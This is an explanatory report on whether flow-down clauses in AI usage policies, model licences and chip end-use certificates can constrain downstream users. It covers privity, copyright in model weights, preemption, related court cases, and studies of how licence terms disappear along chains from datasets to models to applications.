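# Can contractual flow-down obligations constrain how AI models and computing power are used?

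## What a flow-down obligation is and which chains carry it

A flow-down obligation is a contract term that the party receiving it must also impose on the next party down the chain. Government contractors have used such terms for decades. For example, a manufacturer that accepts a security rule from its customer must write the same rule into its orders to suppliers. AI developers now use them to limit how people use a model after other companies resell it, modify it or build it into products. Developers usually set out these limits in a usage policy, a list of permitted and forbidden uses attached to the contract or licence. Sellers of advanced chips get similar promises about who will run the hardware, where, and for what.

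One such chain ran from the AI company Anthropic to the US military. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, Anthropic partnered with the software firm Palantir and with Amazon Web Services in November 2024 as it took its model Claude into national security work. In March 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using a version named Claude Gov on partners' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the partners agreed to a usage policy looser than the commercial one. As of January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, among other things. The policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout.

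Nothing in the software enforced those two prohibitions, and the court called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Once Anthropic had delivered the model to the department or to a prime contractor (a firm that contracts with the government directly), it could not read the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see them. The limit therefore held only to the extent that the partners, the department and the department's contractors chose to honor it. In fall 2025 the department asked for a different clause that would let it, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses", and Anthropic's refusal led to a lawsuit. The department's clause would have applied down the same chain as Anthropic's, but as a permission instead of a prohibition.

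### Three chains

A downstream user is anyone who gets a model, a chip or computing power through one or more intermediaries. Three kinds of chain lead to such users, each with different parties.

| Chain | Parties, from the maker to the last user | Where the promise sits |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Developer; cloud or software partner; business or agency; its staff, contractors and customers | Usage policy, which each service agreement cites |
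| Open weights | Developer; download site; firm that modifies the model; hosting company or application maker; user of the application | Licence that travels with the files |
| Chips and servers | Chip designer; server manufacturer; distributor or reseller; data centre owner; tenant who rents the machines | Sales contracts, end-use certificates, rental terms |

A hosted model runs on servers of the developer or a cloud partner, and users reach it over a network. The developer receives every request when it runs the servers, but may see none when a partner runs them, as with Claude Gov. Further down the chain, the documents can be sparse. Databricks, which sells a data platform with other firms' models on it, lists each model beside its licence and usage policy in *Applicable model developer licenses and terms*. It offers the links "for your convenience" and leaves compliance to the customer.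 Gamma is one link further down because it builds its application on other companies' models. Its *Third Party Terms and Policies* requires customers to comply with the policies of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and several smaller suppliers, policies that may change from time to time. Someone who signs up for this one product has in principle accepted about a dozen sets of rules, though probably few customers have read them.

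Open weights are a model's trained parameters, released so that anyone can download and run them without the developer. A firm can train them further on its own data and put the result online, and another firm can then build an application on it. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, says that once it releases weights, other people can deploy and modify them independently, which "creates different compliance challenges compared with hosted services". It therefore offers the hosted version of its model H3 worldwide but withholds the open-weight licence in some regions.

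The usual document in the hardware chain is the end-use certificate, a buyer's signed statement of who will use the goods, where and for what. A less formal version is called an end-use statement. The restriction passes down the chain with the servers, and each reseller may collect a certificate from its own customer and pass it back up to the manufacturer as assurance. Sending the servers to a user, place or purpose other than the declared one is called diversion, and it is the subject of several recent US prosecutions over AI servers. Renting complicates this, because a data centre can keep every machine at its declared location and still sell the computing power to a tenant on another continent who has signed only the data centre's terms of service.

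### What the clauses require

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which govern the earlier models in its Gemma family of open weights, contain the clearest flow-down clause in any major model licence. Anyone who passes the model on must include Google's use restrictions "as an enforceable provision in any agreement" that governs the model's use or distribution. The distributor must also give later users a copy of the terms and notify them that the restrictions apply. "Distribution" includes offering the model over a network, so a company that fine-tunes Gemma and sells access through a website has to write Google's restrictions into its own terms of service. "Model derivatives" include a new model trained to imitate Gemma, even if it contains none of Gemma's parameters. The text or code that Gemma generates is not a model derivative, and Google claims no rights in it.

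DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, used almost the same words in an older licence. The restrictions "MUST be included as an enforceable provision" in any agreement on use or distribution, according to *Distribution and Downstream License Requirements* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. That licence, too, covers hosting.

Meta instead tries to bind each recipient of its Llama models directly. Under the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), a company that redistributes the model must "provide a copy of this Agreement" with it, and the agreement incorporates Meta's usage policy by reference. The company does not have to write the restrictions into its own contracts, because Meta relies on each recipient becoming its licensee by clicking a button or "by using or distributing any portion" of the materials. Strictly speaking, this is not a flow-down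 obligation, since the intermediary only delivers the document. Under the *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, anyone who accesses or uses the model likewise agrees to the policy. The Llama 3.2 licence exempts people who receive Llama inside a finished product from a commercial term aimed at companies with more than 700 million monthly users, but not from the usage policy. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* keeps both provisions.

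Stability AI, which makes image models, combines the two ideas. It requires distributors to pass on its licence, and its *Acceptable Use Policy* covers people who run the weights on their own machines as well as those who use a model through someone else's platform. The policy's stated penalty is suspension or termination of access, which is a real threat to customers of Stability's own service but little threat to someone who has already downloaded the weights.

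Other licences make the recipient responsible for third parties' use without specifying what the recipient must do. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* requires the user to promise not to "use, or allow others to use" the model for listed purposes. The 2026 licence for MiniMax's M3 model contains the same phrase, and its list of prohibited uses includes using the model to "otherwise support any military purpose". The licence also requires a notice with every copy. "Allow" could mean that a company must screen its customers, or only that it must not knowingly help an army, and the licence prescribes no contract language or check that would settle the matter.

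Several of these texts are already becoming less important because developers changed their terms during 2026. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the newest Gemma models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and the older terms, last modified on April 1, 2026, now refer Gemma 4 users to that licence. Apache still imposes a flow-down obligation, since redistributors must pass on a copy of the licence, but it lists no forbidden uses. Meta followed in August with a new model that also carries the Apache licence, according to *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) from Hugging Face, the main download site for open models. DeepSeek had released its V4 models in April under the MIT licence, which is just as permissive, as Simon Willison noted in *DeepSeek V4* (2026). The newsletter Interconnects AI reported that the chipmaker NVIDIA had replaced its custom licence with a permissive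 one for its Nemotron 3 Ultra model.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, describe a split in which Western companies adopt open licences while the leading Chinese ones add conditions. These conditions apply mostly to companies that host models for others. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3, quoted by Willison (2026), requires a separate agreement from any hosting business whose corporate group takes in more than $20 million a year. Zhipu's licence for GLM-5.3 sets the threshold at $10 billion and says that a host above it "must pass Z.AI's security review" before any commercial use. Brand and Lambert complain that the GLM licence never defines "affiliates", which leaves companies unsure whether they exceed the threshold.

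These terms look mainly commercial, and neither specifies what a host must forbid its customers to do. Unlike the Gemma clause, though, they require a large host to deal with the developer directly, and a host runs the servers and can close customer accounts. A developer that wanted to police use through intermediaries would probably start with such hosts.

The shift also weakens the older clauses, because a company that dislikes the restrictions on an earlier Gemma model can download the newer Gemma 4, which has none. Companies further down a chain can also add restrictions. DeepSeek attached no use limits to V4, but NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026) places people who try the model on NVIDIA's servers under NVIDIA's own trial terms and model agreement. Those terms don't apply to people who download the same weights from Hugging Face, where they are available under the MIT licence.

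### When a clause constrains anyone

Here, a clause constrains a use if it changes what a downstream user does. A clause that fails to do this can still be very effective for assigning blame afterwards. Suppose a reseller's customer uses a model to run a fraud. The developer can point to its usage policy, and the reseller can show that it passed the policy on. Both are then in a better position in court and in the press, even though the clause didn't prevent the fraud. Five things have to happen for a clause to constrain a user who would rather ignore it.

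1. The clause binds the user. Somebody at the fourth link of a chain may never have agreed to anything with the developer, and whether a court would hold that person to the developer's terms is a legal question with no single answer.
2. The clause reaches the user. Each intermediary has to pass it on intact, and one that forgets, or strips out the licence file, breaks the chain for everyone below.
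3. A breach can come to somebody's notice. With Claude Gov, the developer had no view of the prompts.
4. Someone who notices can act, for example by closing an account, refusing the next shipment or going to court.
5. The breach costs more than it earns, after allowing for the odds of getting caught. If a buyer stands to make $1 million from a forbidden use and one breach in twenty leads to a penalty, the penalty has to exceed $20 million before the gamble stops paying.

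A chain can meet four of these conditions and still fail. A developer may have a contract with no loopholes, signed by a known customer, and a large damages clause, but neither will help if the customer runs the model on a network the developer cannot monitor.

The list is too strict for a user who is willing to comply. Large companies have lawyers who read licences and tell engineers what to avoid, whether or not anyone is checking, so for them it may be enough that the clause binds and reaches them. In the Anthropic case, the department asked Anthropic to remove the two prohibitions, although it could have left them in place and ignored them without Anthropic finding out from the model itself. This suggests that the prohibitions mattered to the department, but the evidence is modest because it may have objected on principle to any supplier setting terms for it. It is hard to say how much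 compliance of this kind exists across the industry, because there is no record of the uses that companies avoided.

### Why export controls and defense subcontracting are useful comparisons

AI licences with use restrictions are only a few years old, but people have tried to do much the same thing for decades through two other systems, with chains at least as long.

In defense subcontracting, the government writes clauses into its agreement with the prime contractor, and many of them require the prime to insert the same text into its subcontracts. A subcontractor, meaning a firm that supplies the prime or another subcontractor, then does the same with its own suppliers. The Gemma terms have the same structure, but the government has audited defense contractors and can show how many complied. In export control, the seller collects an end-use certificate from the buyer, and officials may later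 visit the buyer. The US agency in charge of export controls on civilian and dual-use goods is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. In its visits, called post-shipment verifications, officials check after delivery that the goods are where the buyer said they would be and that the buyer uses them as declared. Both systems have therefore produced a long record of checks on signed promises, which the AI licences have not.

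The comparison has limits, partly because statutes back the older promises. A buyer who lies on an end-use certificate for controlled goods may face prosecution, and a contractor who misstates its compliance can owe the government money under anti-fraud statutes. A person who breaks a usage policy has ordinarily broken only a private contract, and the developer has to decide whether a lawsuit is worth the trouble. Physical goods are also easier to inspect than model weights. An inspector can check a server's serial number and see whether the server is still in its building, but copying a file of weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing.

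Both differences make the older systems easier to run than a chain of open-weight licences. When a certificate backed by criminal penalties fails to keep a server in its declared location, a licence file with no inspector is unlikely to do better at controlling model weights that anyone can copy. A success in export control is weaker evidence that such licences would work, because the threat of prosecution may fully explain it.

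The use of a hosted model can be easier to monitor than the use of an exported machine tool. A developer that runs its own servers can examine requests as they arrive, whereas an exporter cannot watch a tool at work in a foreign factory. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and in some cases intervene.

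## Whom the promise legally binds

Suppose Developer A publishes a model's weights under a licence that forbids covert surveillance and requires anyone who passes the model on to impose the same rule. Company B downloads the weights, trains them further and puts its version online without the licence. Company C, which has never dealt with Developer A, downloads that version and builds a tool that reads employees' private messages for their managers. Under American law, Developer A has a reasonable claim against B but probably no contract claim against C, even though C is the one using the model for covert surveillance.

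The reason is privity, the rule that a contract generally creates rights and duties only for the parties to it. B accepted the licence, so B owes Developer A what it promised. Under a clause like the one in Google's older Gemma terms, B broke its promise as soon as it shared the weights without the restrictions, even if nobody misused them. Under Meta's Llama licence, B would be in breach for failing to hand over a copy of the agreement. Developer A would have a weaker case under MiniMax's vaguer "allow others to use" wording, since B could reply that it did not know what C planned.

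The difficulty is that C made no promise to anyone. Henderson, a Princeton computer scientist, and Lemley, a Stanford law professor, write in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't."

Because B dropped the clause, Developer A has no promise from C to enforce. If B had kept a screen that shows Developer A's terms and asks each new user to accept them, C would have a contract with Developer A directly. Henderson and Lemley note that courts have sometimes upheld terms that come with a piece of software and appear to later users. If B had instead copied the restriction into its own terms of service, C would at least have promised B not to spy on people, and Developer A could try to enforce that promise as a third-party beneficiary. This exception to privity lets an outsider enforce a promise that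 the contracting parties intended for the outsider's benefit. Google's phrase "an enforceable provision" does not specify who may enforce the provision, so a careful developer would require B's contract to name the developer.

### The Vizio case

A long-running lawsuit over a smart TV tests the third-party beneficiary exception. In 2018 the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that promotes open-source software, bought a Vizio TV and found that it contained software licensed under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires companies that ship such software to share the source code. According to Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*, the group asked Vizio for the code, considered the response inadequate and sued in 2021. It sued as a buyer of the TV, not as an author of the software. Kühn (2026), in *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice*,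 sets out the group's theory that everyone who buys the device is a third-party beneficiary of the GPL and can demand what the licence requires Vizio to provide.

DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024) reported that a California court refused in December 2023 to decide the case for Vizio without a trial. In February 2026 the court again sent the matter to trial. It considered the buyer's right to sue unsettled, partly because the two sides dispute the evidence about the licence's intent and scope. An older case had already displaced a January trial date, and the court set a new one for August 2026, almost five years after the complaint.

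The Conservancy is at the end of the chain and wants something from an intermediary that accepted the licence. Developer A is at the top and wants to restrain C, a user who accepted nothing, so a win for the Conservancy would do little to help A. It might do more for the people a usage policy protects. An employee whose messages C's tool reads could argue that the surveillance ban exists for her benefit, but she would need a defendant who had agreed to the ban. Her argument would also be harder than the Conservancy's, because the GPL is explicit about what recipients of the software should get, and usage policies rarely give victims any rights.

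### Conditions and promises

Developer A could sue C without a contract if C had infringed A's copyright. Open-source licences rely on this. The owner of a program permits copying on certain conditions, and anyone who copies it without meeting them infringes the copyright. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that the terms of an open-source licence were enforceable copyright conditions. Other licence terms are only promises, called covenants. Breaking a covenant leads to a contract claim, normally for the money lost through the breach, and only against someone who made the promise.

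The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, explained the difference in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). Blizzard's terms banned players of its game World of Warcraft from using bots, programs that play automatically. The court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to the rights that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying and distribution. The ban on bots had no such connection. The court feared that without this requirement, a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement.

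Developer A's licence contains both kinds of term. The duty to pass on the restrictions governs distribution, so a court could plausibly treat it as a condition. The ban on surveillance governs what someone does with a running model and looks much more like the ban on bots. Even if its copyright is solid, Developer A would probably have a stronger claim over unauthorised copies than over surveillance. B distributed the weights without permission, and C's copy would be unauthorised too, unless the licence automatically grants permission to every later recipient.

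### Doubts about copyright in weights

That argument requires the weights to be copyrighted, and Henderson and Lemley think most are not. Weights are numbers that an automated training process adjusts. The US Copyright Office requires a human author with "creative control" over the work, and it has refused to register several AI-generated images for lack of one. It compares a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley extend this reasoning to training, where people choose the data and the method but nobody writes the individual numbers. They add that copyright does not cover procedures or methods of operation, and that weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

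Henderson and Lemley distinguish weights from object code, the ones and zeros of an ordinary program. Copyright protects object code although people can't normally read it, but they argue that object code derives from text that a programmer wrote, whereas weights have no such original. They also reject two fallback claims, one based on the training data and the other on the code that runs the model. Developers mostly don't own their training data, and gathering whatever is available on the internet takes too little creativity to earn a copyright in the collection. Developers may well own the code that runs a model, but users can easily replace it with other software.

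This is a strong argument, but much of it relies on analogy. The Copyright Office guidance concerns material such as text and images, and a developer who carefully selected data to shape a model's behaviour could argue that it exercised more control than someone typing a prompt. The answer may also vary by country. The European Union, for example, has a separate legal right in databases, which the United States lacks.

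Other laws do little to fill the gap. Companies once used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to sue people who broke a website's terms. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in 2021, and it no longer covers misuse of something a person may lawfully access. Henderson and Lemley think even stripping the safeguards from downloaded weights would not violate it, since the developer has already given the user the whole model. Trade secret law is no more help to Developer A, which published the weights for anyone to download.

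### Does copyright law block the contract claim?

Developer A still has its contract with B, but Henderson and Lemley next object that federal copyright law may preempt a claim under that contract. Contract claims arise under state law, and federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are in substance copyright claims. Preemption can apply even to material that has no copyright, because a company could otherwise use a contract to restrict what Congress left free for everyone.

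Courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract that restricts copying or use. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence that came in the box with a database and barred commercial use, because it considered a simple two-party contract not equivalent to a copyright. Many courts have followed it. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, is less willing to enforce such terms. Genius, a website whose users transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of breaking its terms by copying the transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and in 2022 the court rejected the claim as an attempt to control copying by contract. In 2024 Judge William Alsup, a federal trial judge in California, went further in a suit by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collects and sells public posts. He found that X's terms would create a private copyright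 system in conflict with the one Congress enacted.

Henderson and Lemley consider bans on training a competing model the most vulnerable, since the facts would closely resemble those in the Genius case. Limits on harmful use have better prospects, because a court could see a ban on writing malicious code, for example, as a matter of public safety separate from copying. They expect narrow, specific terms to do better than vague ones, although even these could fail if other judges adopt Alsup's approach. Developer A's surveillance ban has so little to do with copying that it is a poor basis for a copyright claim but fairly likely to survive as a contract term.

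The duty to pass the ban on is harder to assess. It regulates distribution, as copyright law does, but it also requires B to write a clause, which copyright law never requires. The Vizio litigation gives some support to the view that copyright law does not preempt such a duty. According to the Software Freedom Conservancy, a federal judge found an "extra element" beyond copyright in its claim and returned the case to state court. DLA Piper reported that the state court's 2023 order also held that copyright law did not preempt the contract claim. That claim concerned a duty to supply source code, which resembles a duty to supply a contract term because both require the distributor to act. But these were early rulings in one case, about ordinary code written by people.

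### Weak assent and damages that are hard to prove

A contract also requires agreement, and US courts accept fairly weak evidence of it online. They generally enforce "clickwrap" terms, which a user must click to accept. They do not enforce "browsewrap" terms, which are posted somewhere on a site and supposedly bind anyone who uses it. Pages that mention the terms beside a sign-in button fall in between. Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official repository has to click to accept its terms, so a company in B's position has probably agreed.

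C's position is different because C may never have seen the licence. Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly re-upload models with altered or missing terms, and they found a third-party page that offered Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model, with no terms. Under Meta's licence, merely using the model counts as agreement, which is close to browsewrap for a user who never saw the licence.

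Even if Developer A overcomes all of this and wins against B, contract damages normally compensate the claimant's own loss, and a developer that gave its weights away lost no fee when B left out the licence. The employees suffered the harm, but they aren't parties to the case. Henderson and Lemley point out that X could not show an injury from the copying of posts it did not own, and they expect AI companies to have similar trouble over outputs in which they claim no rights.

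Developer A could ask for a court order instead of money. The Software Freedom Conservancy is doing this in its case against Vizio, seeking the source code and no compensation. Baker Botts think the group may struggle to prove a financial loss but note that the court could order Vizio to hand over the code. A court could order B to attach the licence to future copies, but C would still have the copy it downloaded.

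### Lawsuits by developers

Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that no developer had tried to enforce its usage terms through monetary penalties or an injunction, although companies had suspended accounts. The developer of Stable Diffusion did not sue people who used the model to make sexual images of real people without consent, even though its licence terms would prohibit this. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the owners of websites that used open models to make such images. In 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites that hosted unofficial copies of Llama, but it gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the notices.

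The two authors suspect that developers hold back from suing because they doubt their terms would survive in court. They also offer a less flattering explanation. AI companies train on material they scrape from websites, sometimes against those sites' terms, so a developer that won a case over its own terms would strengthen the position of everyone suing it for scraping. If this is the main reason, the lack of lawsuits is weak evidence about the law. Closing an account is also much cheaper than suing, at least for developers that run their own servers.

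More recent disputes concern distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of violating its terms of service. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports that they generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic called for "rapid, coordinated action" by the industry, policymakers and others (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic later made a similar accusation, and Gizmodo observed that the company again relied on its terms of service and did not allege anything definitively illegal.

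Privity should be less of an obstacle here than in C's case, because whoever opened the accounts dealt directly with Anthropic. But the rule at issue restricts copying a model's abilities, and Henderson and Lemley consider such rules the easiest for a defendant to defeat.

### Chips and the exhaustion of patent rights

A chip designer typically holds patents on its products, so it doesn't share the developers' uncertainty about ownership. But a patent holder's rights in a particular item end when it sells that item, a rule called exhaustion. The leading case is *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017). Lexmark sold printer cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use them once and not resell them. Impression Products acquired the empty cartridges, refilled them and sold them. It had no contract with Lexmark, so Lexmark sued for patent infringement. The Supreme Court held that selling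 a cartridge exhausted Lexmark's patent rights in it, even if the customer had accepted restrictions or the sale took place abroad. Lexmark could still bring contract claims against the customers.

AI hardware can follow the same chain. If a chip designer sells processors to a server manufacturer with a ban on resale to certain buyers, and the manufacturer ignores the ban, the designer may sue it for breach of contract. The designer cannot use its patents to stop the company that ends up with the servers. Export-control law can bind that company because the government's rules apply to the goods as well as to the parties to the sales contract.

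A supplier can avoid exhaustion by keeping ownership and renting out the machines. It may also attach terms to the software that a chip needs, which suppliers usually license rather than sell. Copyright in such software is more certain than copyright in model weights, although a ban on particular uses would still have to pass the test from the Blizzard case.

### The case for behavioural licences

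In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2022), Danish Contractor, Daniel McDuff and colleagues argued that ethical guidelines for AI are hard to enforce, so developers should write limits on use into the licences for their software and models, where the limits would have legal force. Henderson and Lemley doubt that such limits have legal force for most publicly released models.

Even so, Henderson and Lemley accept that such terms have some effect. A company may comply to avoid a long lawsuit, even one it would probably win. They also cite the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel they should keep to contracts that the law would not enforce. They worry that the terms influence the wrong people. A licence term may deter a researcher who is testing a model's safeguards in good faith, while someone running a scam has little reason to care about it.

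### Contracts between businesses

Most of the objections lose force if Developer A and B negotiate and sign a contract. B has then plainly agreed to the terms. Copyright in the weights matters less, because B made its promise whether or not anyone owns them. Preemption is also less of a threat, since Alsup expressly distinguished X's mass terms from "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". The preemption risk is probably higher in New York, where the Second Circuit has been readier to reject contract claims that resemble copyright claims. The parties can also ease the problem of proving damages by fixing a reasonable sum in advance or by agreeing when Developer A may terminate the deal.

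Fastcase, a legal research company, licensed data to Alexi, which makes AI tools for lawyers. According to Proskauer, Fastcase accused Alexi of using the data beyond the licence, terminated the agreement and sued for breach of contract, among other claims. Alexi denied any breach and argued that the agreement was never meant to rule out its generative AI product. In December 2025 it asked the court to restore the earlier arrangement while the case continued. Fastcase supplied data rather than a model, but the contract still gave it access that it could withdraw, and losing that access evidently mattered to Alexi before any court had awarded damages.

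Privity is the one objection that applies equally to negotiated contracts and public licences. C has not signed the agreement between Developer A and B, however carefully they draft it. Developer A can make B promise to bind C, and can reserve a right to enforce B's contract with C, but both steps work only if B puts the necessary terms in that contract. A negotiated contract does give Developer A a known company to hold responsible, and that company may have assets and want to keep the relationship.

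### California's required licence term

Legislators can also give a licence term legal backing that a private contract lacks. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires large providers of generative AI to embed a hidden marker in the images, video and audio their systems produce, so that others can identify the material as AI-generated. A provider that licenses its system to another company must "require by contract" that the licensee keep the system capable of including the marker. If the provider discovers that a licensee has removed this capability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system.

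The Act applies to publicly accessible systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users. The National Law Review explained that a later law, the California Legislature's *AB-853 California AI Transparency Act* (2025), moved the Act's effective date from January 1 to August 2, 2026. TechInformed reported that the Act has taken effect. AB-853 did not amend the section on licences.

This arrangement avoids several of Henderson and Lemley's objections. A provider that breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a licensee keeps using the licensed system after losing its licence, the state attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can ask a court to stop it, according to the California Legislature's summary of the original bill. Their case rests on the statute, so it does not depend on whether the provider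 owns a copyright or has lost money. Henderson and Lemley would still prefer laws that ban harmful uses directly, because a system of private licences depends on companies wanting to enforce them.

The Act is also narrow, protecting a single technical feature without forbidding surveillance, fraud or any other use. A provider has to revoke a licence only when it knows of the change, and it may never find out if the licensee runs the model on its own machines. The provider must bind its licensee, but the section on licences does not require the licensee to bind the next company. If B disabled the marker in Developer A's model, the state could act against B once Developer A had revoked B's licence. It is unclear whether C, which received the model from B, would count as Developer A's licensee.

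## What happens to use restrictions when model weights are copied

Company C never saw Developer A's ban on surveillance because Company B put its modified model online without the licence. Several research teams have tried to measure how often this happens by comparing licence information on Hugging Face, which hosts models and training datasets, with licence files on GitHub, where programmers publish application code. The teams that followed models into applications found few traces of the original restrictions there, but it is less clear how many users are therefore free of them.

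### Models that start without a restriction

Most popular models have no use restrictions that copying could remove. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. Only 106 (21.2%) came with a usage policy, while 61.4% had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample, but neither the licences nor the model cards (the description pages on Hugging Face) mention it. Someone who downloads Qwen under Apache 2.0 could reasonably believe that no usage policy exists.

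McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, counted licences on a much larger scale. Of 1.7 million model repositories, almost 650,000 had a licence, and 12.1% of those licences limited how people may use the model. The team also ran a website where developers could assemble a licence from 10 mandatory and 15 optional clauses. In 14 months, people created 308 customised licences, not counting obvious tests, and more than half covered models. Bans on deception, lawbreaking and malware were the most popular.

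McDuff and colleagues describe adoption of restricted licences as rising. The trend in market share is less clear, because an earlier study they cite found that the share of restricted licences had grown for 18 months from mid-2022, to over 20%. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which counts downloads instead of models, reported that licences with usage policies were displacing open ones. These studies predate 2026, when Google and Meta released new open models under Apache 2.0.

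### Missing licence files

Developers who choose a licence on Hugging Face usually do so by adding a tag to the model card. The tag only names the licence, and the developer may never upload the text that contains its terms. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (February 2026), Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada examined supply chains in which the dataset, model and application were all labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD. All three licences require anyone who redistributes the work to keep the licence text and copyright notice. Only 4.2% of the 4,077 models included the full licence text, compared with 91.9% of the 16,408 applications.

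For the few datasets and models that had both the text and a notice, the team then checked whether the notice reappeared further down the chain. It did in 16 of 58 models trained on such datasets (27.59%, though the sample is very small) and in 121 of 2,104 links from such models to applications (5.75%).

These numbers are evidence about record-keeping. None of the three licences forbids any particular use, so the audit did not measure how often use restrictions disappear or how often people violate them. The results are still relevant to restricted models, because a use restriction is often in the same kind of file, and a developer who doesn't copy a one-page MIT licence is unlikely to copy a longer one. Of the 27 applications built on both a well-documented dataset and a well-documented model, however, 12 kept both notices.

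### From a base model to a fine-tuned one

When a developer fine-tunes someone else's model and uploads the result, the new model gets its own licence tag. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that the licence changed in 14.98% of 320,065 links between a model and one derived from it. Some changes are harmless, since a permissive licence lets a developer add conditions. But when Google's older Gemma licence changed, the new tag was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, even though Gemma's terms require distributors to pass those terms on. Llama licences tended to change in the same direction. Laufer and colleagues think developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement. Some developers may also have chosen a familiar tag without reading the original terms.

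Merging makes this worse because it combines the parameters of several models, each of which may have a different licence. If the new model card lists only one licence, its readers won't see the others. Wrong or incomplete tags also carry over into research on merging. For example, FuseChat-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which appears in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026), has an Apache 2.0 tag although it derives from Llama 3.1. The researchers treated it as also subject to Meta's licence, but a developer in a hurry would probably rely on the tag. According to Laufer and colleagues, however, merged models are considerably rarer than other derivatives.

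Some developers do pass the terms on. The makers of Bode, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, copied Meta's list of prohibited uses into the *Bode Acceptable Use Policy* under their own model's name and said they were following Meta's policy. Chae and colleagues note that DeepSeek puts its distilled models under both the MIT licence and the terms of the models it built them from. This preserves the original restrictions, but users who check only the MIT licence will miss them.

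### From a model to an application

The Queen's University team had studied this step a few months earlier in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used the term "license drift" for the gradual loss of obligations between datasets, models and applications. They collected licence data on 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models, then searched GitHub for code that used any of 9,112 popular models. To exclude projects that only mentioned a model, they analysed the structure of the code and kept the 136,375 repositories that loaded one.

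Of 362,424 links between a model and an application, 128,568 (35.5%) had conflicting licences. In 84.9% of these conflicts, the application had a permissive licence and the model had one written for machine learning, a category that includes most licences with use restrictions. Only 0.4% of applications that used a model with a machine learning licence had a machine learning licence themselves.

The 35.5% conflict rate depends heavily on how one defines a conflict. Jewitt and colleagues assumed that an application must include the model's original terms even if its own code is under another licence. When they applied the European Commission's compatibility table, which has no rules for AI licences, the rate fell to 3.2%.

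A missing label may not mean a missing restriction. An application on GitHub may contain no weights, only a line of code that downloads the model from Hugging Face when someone runs it. An MIT label on that code does not apply to the model, and the person running it may still have to accept Meta's terms to get Llama. The 0.4% figure therefore measures how rarely application developers repeat a restriction, not how rarely users encounter one. Omitting the restriction matters more when a company bundles the weights with its product or offers the model through a website, because its customers never visit the model's page.

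In a follow-up study, *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 complete chains from dataset to model to application. They found that machine-learning licences carried over in 55.8% of steps from dataset to model but only 4.2% of steps from model to application. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a licence with use restrictions. Of the 321 applications that used it and had a known licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's licence label. The study covers only models whose makers disclose their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, and compares licence labels, not the legal texts.

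Copyleft licences, which require anyone who builds on a work to keep the same terms, survived the last step much more often, at 39.0%. Jewitt and colleagues point out that programmers have had tools for copyleft and practice with it for decades. Use restrictions have neither, so they might survive more often if application developers got warnings about them.

### How losses add up

A restriction is less likely to reach the last user when it must pass through more intermediaries. Suppose each of *n* intermediaries passes it on with probability *p*, independently of the others. The restriction then reaches the last user with probability *p*ⁿ. With four intermediaries and *p* = 0.9, this is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so about a third of users at the end would get no restriction even though nine in ten intermediaries did what they promised. With *p* = 0.85, roughly the rate at which Laufer and colleagues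 saw licences stay the same, the probability is about 0.52.

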